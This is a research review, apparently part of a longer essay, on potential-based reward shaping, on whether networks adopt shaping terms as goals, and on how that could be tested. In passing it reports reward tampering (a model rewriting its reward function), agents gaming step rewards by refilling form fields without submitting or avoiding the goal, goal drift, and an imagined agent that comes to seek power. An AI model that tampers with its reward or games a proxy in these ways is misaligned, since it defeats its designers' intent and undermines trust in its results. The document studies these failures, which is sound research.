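A *curiosity bonus* rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar states. It depends on what the agent has already seen, so an ordinary potential over states can't express it. Forbes and colleagues found a general way to make such bonuses cancel. Their method adds the bonus as usual and subtracts it later in the same episode, enlarged to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 becomes a deduction of about 0.11 ten steps later.

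The programmer can choose the delay. Forbes and colleagues argue that a long delay may be useful because the agent then takes longer to learn that the bonus is worthless overall. They expect agents to seek the bonus at first and later stop seeking it wherever it conflicts with the task.

They tested this with PPO in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal. The bonus was α/n on the nth visit to a state within an episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the agent can gain by delaying, because one step of delay reduces the goal reward by at most 0.005 of its value, while a second visit to a square adds 0.0125. The table shows the results for this setting. In the last three rows, the program also subtracted the average bonus so that the bonuses were not all positive.

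| Curiosity bonus | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | – |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end of the episode | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Taken back after 1 step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

Cancelling the bonus made training faster and the finished routes shorter. But agents whose bonus was cancelled only at the end of the episode still took 51 steps on average, when about 36 would have been enough. Like the agents with the plain bonus, they had been encouraged to wander, and they still wandered somewhat even though it no longer increased their total reward. Forbes and colleagues suggest that a long delay can mislead an agent so much that it doesn't settle on the best policy in reasonable time.

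This is some of the best evidence that a cancelling reward can affect a network's behaviour after training has levelled off, but it is weak evidence of absorption. The agents received the bonus until training ended, and poor value estimates could lengthen their routes without any attraction to unfamiliar squares. Forbes and colleagues also report the spread across 16 parallel copies of the environment, which doesn't show how much separate training runs would differ. In an easier setting with γ = 0.99, every method ended with routes of 36 or 37 steps.

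### A harder game

In long episodes the deduction can become enormous. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports tests on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which agents rarely score without a curiosity bonus. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, taking back an early bonus at the end can mean multiplying it by roughly 10¹⁹. The two runs with this method, one of each variant, settled almost immediately on standing still and never scored.

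Taking the bonus back after one step avoided the explosion, but these agents still scored significantly less than agents with the plain curiosity bonus. The experimenters also tried the method of Behboudian and colleagues, which fades the bonus out, and set the bonus to reach zero halfway through training. Scores were good at first, but they dropped as the bonus approached zero and never recovered, so the networks lost what they had learned from the bonus as training continued without it.

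The paper's proposed correction, which changes the bonus only where it would alter the ranking of actions, did better. A version that phases the correction in gradually beat the plain bonus over 20 runs each (p = 0.038). The method's shaping rewards don't have to cancel, so its success provides little evidence about potentials.

### Potentials that only rise

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) use a potential that may depend on everything that has happened in training, and the program doesn't subtract it when an episode ends. If the potential can only rise and has an upper limit, it must eventually almost stop rising, after which no policy can gain much by raising it further. They prove that in this case the best policy under the shaped reward comes arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task.

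Their Mountain Car experiment shows the difference that the form makes. The car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed for the other, so its distance from the bottom of the valley is a natural hint. They trained PPO agents with three versions of it, ten runs each:

- *A plain bonus for distance* made the car go farther early on. Later the agent learned to avoid the goal, since reaching it would end the supply of bonuses.
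- *Distance as an ordinary potential* prevented this but didn't help the agent learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the car loses reward whenever it rolls back, which it has to do to build up speed.
- *The greatest distance reached so far in training*, smoothed over time, helped the agent reach the goal sooner and did not lead it to avoid the goal.

The ordinary potential preserved the task's goal but did not help the agent learn it. Müller and Kudenko's results on the same task do not show whether shifting the potential, or basing it on speed, would have made it useful.

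A second experiment concerns agents that learn how to learn. A network had ten pulls on two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%, without knowing which was which. During training, Lidayan and colleagues rewarded it for pulling whichever machine had paid out first. When they added this reward as a plain bonus, the network stuck with that machine even if it was the worse one. Using the reward as a potential sped up learning, and the network still ended with the best strategy, which included abandoning the first machine to pay out whenever later evidence went against it.

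### Marks on the finished network

The running robots trained with direct rewards had an average body height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target of 0.60. Those trained with the potential form averaged 0.639. One would expect this if the direct reward had made the target height an end and the potential had not. But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* compares only these two heights, and without the height of the unshaped robots, one can't tell whether the potential moved the robots towards the target at all.

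Robots trained with only the base reward tended to run with their legs turned inward, probably because this kept them from falling early in training, and the habit persisted. Robots trained with either form of shaping ran with straighter legs. The potential-based shaping reward was supposed to cancel out, but it still changed the final gait in the direction it rewarded.

There are two innocent explanations. First, the experimenters left the discount factor out of the shaping term because training was unstable with it, so the shaping rewards did not fully cancel. Second, straight legs serve the task, since robots with inward-turned legs often fell in fast turns. The potential may simply have helped training avoid that posture, as shaping is meant to do.

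Rewarding a network for something that works against the task is more informative. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* includes such a case. A simulated robot arm had to open a door, and a second network learned the potential from comparisons of pairs of images. In one condition, a program gave the wrong answer to every comparison, so the potential favoured states farther from success. Over 20 runs, agents trained with this potential were slower at first than agents without shaping. But they still learned to open the door, and eventually did better than the unshaped agents, perhaps because the misleading rewards made them explore more.

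The same paper also added learned preferences directly to the base reward, using a real image model that often made mistakes. In three of the five tasks in the main comparison, these direct rewards kept agents from learning good policies, whereas the potential form did better than no shaping in all five. An agent with a strong and lasting attraction to whatever the misleading potential had favoured should have left the door closed. But a weak attraction could go unnoticed, because the prize for opening the door would outweigh it, much as the prize in the corridor outweighs a bonus of 0.1.

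### When the potential and the goal come apart

Every study described here measures how fast agents learn, how well they do at the task, or what mistakes they make on the way. Even in tests on new maps, the potential still leads to the goal. In the crossing tasks, the line moves from map to map, but the goal is always in the same corner, where both main potentials are highest, so the score can't show whether a network heads for the goal or for high potential.

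None of these studies trains networks with and without a potential and then compares their choices where the potential and the original reward favor different actions. This would be easy to do on the crossing grids. After training, the experimenter would switch off learning, move the goal out of the corner, and record where each agent goes.

Such a test needs the unshaped networks for comparison, because they too might walk to the corner, where they always found the goal in training. Experiments on goal misgeneralization have produced such errors without any shaping, so only a difference between the groups would be evidence of absorption. The groups would also have to be equally good at the original task, because a potential that helps an agent find the opening changes which squares it trains on. A third group could be trained with a plain bonus too small to change the best policy. The bonus's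 direct effect on the weights makes absorption more likely, so this group would show whether the test can detect it.

Ten runs per group might not be enough. The unshaped agents on LavaCrossing with the larger view scored an average of 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.32, although they differed only in their random seeds.

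## Whether trained networks adopt shaping terms as goals

Without such a comparison, we can judge whether networks adopt shaping terms as goals only from arguments about what reward does to a network and from experiments in which networks learned the wrong goal without any shaping.

### Two views of reward

Textbooks usually describe reinforcement learning as producing an agent that maximises its reward. If trained networks come close to that, a potential gives them no new goal to adopt, since a near-optimal policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount with or without it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that this holds even for networks that see only part of the grid, because the shaping rewards telescope along every path, whatever the agent can see. In their experiments, the only exception is an episode that reaches the time limit, which can change the gap between two policies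 by at most about 0.08 times the largest potential.

The weak point of this view is that real networks may not come close to maximising reward. *Reward Function Design* is an online essay on how reward might give advanced AI better motives. Its author says in the comments that most learning algorithms end up maximising reward after unlimited time in a finite, fully explored environment, but that otherwise "all bets are off".

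Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the textbook view misdescribes what reward does. In policy-gradient training, a reward changes the weights to strengthen whatever computation led to the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins. Training therefore strengthens the computations for spotting rubbish and approaching bins, but not the pursuit of reward, because nothing in the network was pursuing reward at the time.

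Turner considers shaping the most prominent counterexample to reading a reward function as a statement of terminal preferences. Someone who gives a dog a treat for lifting its front paws is teaching it to stand on its hind legs, and doesn't value the lifted paws for their own sake. This describes well what designers do, but it offers them little reassurance, because if reward is a tool for building behaviour, a trained network won't necessarily treat something as a means just because its designer does.

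Turner also answers the objection that training must produce reward maximisers because it selects for high reward. Training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, training also selects for reaching red objects. If the goal always lies where the potential is highest, training also selects for climbing the potential.

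### A story about diamonds

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* imagines how someone might train an AI to care about diamonds. He stresses that he made up the details, so the story illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it. The trainers start with a robot whose network has already learned a lot from data and human demonstrations. They reward it for approaching a diamond, which Turner labels reward shaping. Later they replace the diamond with other objects and penalise the robot for approaching them, so that the network relies on the diamond rather than shininess. These trainers want the network to absorb the shaping reward, which is supposed to leave a lasting interest in diamonds.

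Besides a drive to acquire diamonds, the agent ends up with a separate attraction to seeing them and being near them, which its designers didn't ask for. When some are close by, it may go and look at them and miss a chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere.

The agent in the story also comes to seek power, although nobody rewarded it for that. Power helps with so many tasks that training keeps strengthening the habit of seeking it, until the motive is "terminalized into its weights" and the agent no longer has to work out that power would get it more diamonds. This step involves no shaping term. On Turner's view, a means can become an end by coming before the base reward often enough, so a network may adopt a means as an end even if its designer never shapes the reward.

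### Replies to Turner

The writer Gwern Branwen objects that training can produce a network that itself pursues reward. In his example, a network chooses between two levers, and the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple network learns to pull left and keeps doing so even if the rewards are swapped after training. Turner's description fits this network. But suppose the network has a memory, can see its past rewards, and was trained with rewards that sometimes swapped. With its weights frozen, it might pull the wrong lever five times, receive nothing, and then switch. The outer training algorithm only strengthened what worked, which in this case was an inner procedure for finding reward.

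If such a network's inner procedure adds up discounted rewards over the whole episode, the shaping theorem applies and a potential cancels, as it does for any far-sighted agent. If the procedure looks only a step or two ahead, the reward of 0.9 for taking the paperclip will attract it. The network that Lidayan and colleagues trained on two slot machines behaved like the far-sighted kind, since it learned to abandon the machine its potential had favoured.

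In 2025, Turner withdrew his argument that a network has no concept of reward early in training, so training can't strengthen the pursuit of reward. Language models first learn to predict text, some of it about AI and reward, so they may already be able to consider what would score well when reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen that. Turner now thinks it more likely that a model will pursue reward for its own sake, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce this spontaneously. He cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model could rewrite its own reward function and did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

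Pursuing reward, however, is different from absorbing a shaping term as a goal. A pure reward-seeker would stop fetching paperclips as soon as they no longer brought reward, whereas a network that had absorbed the paperclip term would keep fetching them. The rarity of reward tampering is therefore weak evidence about whether networks absorb shaping terms.

### What strengthening does with a potential

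On a simple reading of Turner's mechanism, the reward of 0.9 for taking the paperclip strengthens paperclip-fetching. But potential-based shaping also gives a negative reward whenever the potential falls. Entering the goal with the paperclip brings a shaping reward of −1, which cancels the prize. If each reward affected only the step just before it, shaping would train both an attraction to paperclips and a reluctance to enter the goal.

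The exact policy gradient, however, weights each action by all the reward that follows it. The potential then acts only as a baseline, and its contribution to the gradient averages to zero.

A potential's effects on the training updates average out separately for every weight in the network. This matters on Turner's view, which is about internal computations that might change without any visible change in behaviour. On average, a potential neither strengthens nor weakens any of these computations, so it can't steadily build up a liking for paperclips the way even a bonus of 0.1 can build up a liking for stepping right.

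An inaccurate critic or an unlucky run of samples could still push the network toward the paperclip early in training. Whether that attraction lasts depends on whether it lowers the agent's return. Fetching the paperclip from A lowers the return by 0.17 a trip, so further training works against the habit. But if the paperclip is on C, which the agent crosses anyway, a network that heads first for the paperclip and then for the goal takes the same steps as one that heads for the goal throughout. Both get a return of 0.90 from B, so neither the base reward nor the potential would train the attraction away.

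Absorption therefore seems most likely with the potentials designers actually choose, which point towards the goal. The base reward corrects an attraction to something useless, but not an attraction to a real means to the goal. So the robot arm that learned to open a door despite a reversed potential is weaker evidence against absorption than it first appears. However, the base reward also reinforces heading for C, so a network might acquire the same attraction without any potential.

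Agents that plan may behave differently again. *Reward Function Design* describes agents that use a learned value function to compare plans. Training makes this function match reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. The essay's example is a person who avoids an addictive drug because they have learned to evaluate taking it as bad, even though their brain's reward system would register the drug as good.

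With potential-based shaping, the critic learns V − Φ. A planner that adds the shaping rewards along the way to the critic's estimate gets the right answer, because those rewards make up for the potential subtracted from the estimate. A planner that uses only the critic's estimate underrates each state by its potential. If the potential is V\*, the critic rates every square in the corridor at zero, so the planner scores the square beside the goal the same as the square beside the pit. The planner would then place no value on the means, which is the reverse of absorption.

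### Networks that learn the wrong goal

Experiments provide good evidence that networks can pursue something that merely accompanied reward in training. In what researchers call *goal misgeneralization*, a network keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them as if it had a different goal. That goal, or *proxy*, called for nearly the same behaviour during training.

The early examples come from Langosco and colleagues, who in 2022 trained agents on modified video games. In one game, the agent earned reward by reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. In another, the agent collected keys and earned reward by using them to open chests. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so the agent could use every key. When keys outnumbered chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. This is close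 to a case of an agent adopting a means as an end, although the reward function never rewarded collecting keys.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much contrary experience it takes to prevent such mistakes. They built three maze games in which a mouse can pursue either the true goal or a proxy. In most training levels, the two called for the same behaviour. In the rest, which they call *distinguishing* levels, a mouse that pursued the proxy could lose true reward. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the trained networks on 256 distinguishing levels.

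| Game | True goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the mouse still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels it scored highly on the proxy measure, so it was not simply lost. The coin game needed a smaller share. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the 2022 experiments had shown that placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of levels was enough.

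Rare exceptions can fail to correct a network because they barely change its average return. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and a mouse that always goes to the corner gets 0 in those levels instead of 1. Its average return is only 0.01 below the best possible. If training gets no closer to the optimum than that, it could still produce this mouse, which would fail in every level if the cheese were never in the corner after training. This shows only that the mistake is possible. Which of the nearly optimal policies a network learns depends on the network and the training method.

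Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a remedy based on *regret*, the gap between the return a policy gets on a level and the best return possible there. A second program searches for levels with high regret, and the network is trained on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program will tend to pick levels where the cheese is away from the corner. They proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its return on any mix of levels is within the same margin of the optimum.

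In Cheese in the Corner, every version of the remedy worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. The most capable version, which could edit levels and was given the exact best return, worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. But the best return is usually unknown. In Keys and Chests, the same level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best return from experience. The mouse rarely gets a high score by chance where chests are scarce, so the method probably underestimated how much more it could have scored.

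The mice learned these proxies from the reward for the true goal, without a shaping term, so a test of whether networks adopt shaping terms as goals needs a comparison group trained without shaping.

Potential-based shaping leaves every policy's regret unchanged, so a corner-seeking mouse has the same regret with or without the potential. If shaping changes the share of distinguishing levels that a network needs, it must do so by affecting the learning process.

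A helpful potential may bring training closer to the optimum, making it less likely to produce a mouse that ignores 1% of levels. But a potential that is highest in the corner may give early updates an extra push toward the corner.

### Agents that linger on a rewarded step

Language models that act as agents, using software over many turns, provide more recent examples of an intermediate step replacing the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns against rewarding a web agent separately for each step of completing a form. If filling in a field earns reward by itself, the model learns to fill in fields repeatedly and never submits the form. These bonuses are not potential-based, because the reward is never subtracted later. The guide recommends giving the step rewards only if the agent reaches the real goal.

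This is a practitioner's lesson without measurements, but the mechanism is the same as in the agents that Marklund and colleagues describe as treating means as ends. It doesn't show that the agent has adopted the shaping term as a goal, because the agent lingers while lingering still earns reward.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, came closer to comparing potentials with direct rewards. Their agents carry out long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged sales database. After every turn, a program compares the agent's files with a hidden correct version and computes a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. The agent receives a reward of 0.25 times each change in Φ, plus 1 if it submits work that passes a strict check.

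Each step's reward is the undiscounted change in a potential, but the final potential isn't zero. An attempt that ends at a progress score of 0.8 still gets a reward of 0.2 even if it fails. Hu and colleagues do this on purpose because their training method compares attempts at the same task. When every attempt fails, the network learns nothing unless some failures score higher than others.

Partial progress has thus become an added end. Hu and colleagues prove that a less reliable policy can receive a higher average reward than a more reliable one only if its success rate is less than 20 percentage points lower. For instance, a policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends at 0.9 averages about 0.74, while one that succeeds 55% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages about 0.69.

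They also trained a smaller model with three different rewards and tested each version on 18 tasks, with five attempts per task.

| Reward in training | Average score | Attempts fully solved | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Final check only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Changes in progress, plus final check | 0.29 | 7% | 11% |
| Level of progress at every turn, plus final check | 0.29 | 6% | 6% |

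The model rewarded for its level of progress at every turn made longer attempts, and more of them reached the text limit before the model submitted anything. This would be expected if the model had come to value being in a promising state for its own sake. But the two progress rewards also assigned credit differently. The version based on changes credited each action with later rewards, while the version based on levels counted only the current turn's reward. The number of tasks solved differed by one out of 18.

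In one attempt, the trained larger model finished a database completely, reaching a progress score of 1, but never submitted it. The omission could reflect absorption, since submission was the one step the progress reward didn't reward, or it may be unrelated to that reward. Neither the trained nor the untrained model submitted a correct database in any of the 192 attempts on this kind of task. On 18 computing tasks from a separate benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, training raised the larger model's success rate from 4% to 10%, whereas a strong habit of making progress without finishing should have lowered it.

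Lingering can also fade during training. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents at first spent their whole time budget on the first two subgoals because they did not yet know how to continue. By the last phase of training, they moved through the subgoals at a steady pace. The completion rates don't isolate the effect of the reward's form, so they aren't evidence for or against potential-based shaping.

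A subgoal can also take over without any shaping reward. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "goal drift", in which an agent's temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. In a typical case, an agent assigned to check other agents' answers rejects answers that already meet the requirements. Its assigned role is enough to explain this. So when a language model keeps pursuing an intermediate step that is no longer needed, the cause may be its instructions, its earlier training on text, or a reward still given for that step.

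### Separating the potential from the goal

*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) compares networks that differ only in their shaping. It trains PPO agents to play a broker in a trading game whose best policy is known exactly. Ten networks form five pairs. Both networks in a pair start with the same weights and are trained on the same market data, but only one receives a potential-based term, with the optimal value function as its potential.

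Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. It also brought actions slightly closer to the ideal, but that interval included zero too. Both changes were favourable in only three of the five pairs. With the same spread, twenty pairs would narrow the payoff interval to roughly ±2.5. Even a larger sample wouldn't test whether a network had absorbed the potential, because the potential favours the correct action everywhere, and a network that had absorbed it would still play well.

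Moving the goal on the crossing grids would separate it from the potential. But if the experimenter moves it only after training, every network may go to the old corner, which would hide any difference between shaped and unshaped networks. A more sensitive test, based on the method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, is to train both groups with the goal elsewhere in various shares of levels, while keeping the potential highest in the old corner. If unshaped networks learn to follow the goal when it is elsewhere in 10% of levels, and shaped networks need 20%, the potential has probably left the shaped networks with a tendency to go to the corner.

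### Removing the goal's worth

Another test is to delete the prize and see whether the agent still seeks high potential, to check whether it would still want the means if it led to nothing. But a frozen network without memory can't tell that the prize is gone unless its absence is visible. Otherwise it would keep doing what used to work out of habit, like the simple network in Gwern's example, and so would the unshaped network.

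A better version would include a signal, such as a coloured light, that shows the agent whether the prize gives a reward on that trip. Both groups would train with the light. When the prize is off, the potential gives every policy the same return, measured from the start of the trip, so on average these trips train the agent neither to climb the potential nor to avoid it. If the shaped networks still climb it more often than the unshaped ones, they must have carried the tendency over from trips with the prize on. A group with a plain bonus could again serve as a check, if the experimenter also switches off the bonus whenever the prize is off.

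In the database task, the user could tell the language model that the finished database is no longer useful and ask for a one-line summary instead. An agent that had adopted the progress reward as a goal might continue the repairs. The model that Hu and colleagues trained on the final check alone would have to receive the same instruction for comparison, because a language model may also be thorough out of habit.

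Turner proposed a similar choice to test for reward-seeking. The model can either complete the task without reward or receive reward without completing the task, and he would look for models that choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. An experimenter could adapt this to test for absorption by offering progress that no longer earns reward. A model that had absorbed the progress term would still have a reason to choose it, while a reward-seeking model would not.

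### Retraining on a new task

A weak attraction might not show in any single choice but could still affect how fast a network learns something else. The experimenter would train the shaped and unshaped networks, now without shaping, on two new tasks. The goal would lie where the old potential was high in one task and where it was low in the other.

Two tasks are necessary because shaping may only have made the network better at navigating. In that case, it should learn both new tasks faster than the unshaped network. If shaping instead left the network attracted to high potential, it should have an advantage on the first task that shrinks or reverses on the second.

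Once shaping stops, the critic trained with shaping pushes the actor away from states of high potential, which could hide an attraction to them in this test. The experimenter can correct for this by adding Φ back to the critic's predictions. Giving every network a new critic would also work, but the first updates would be noisier and could erase a weak attraction before anyone measured it.
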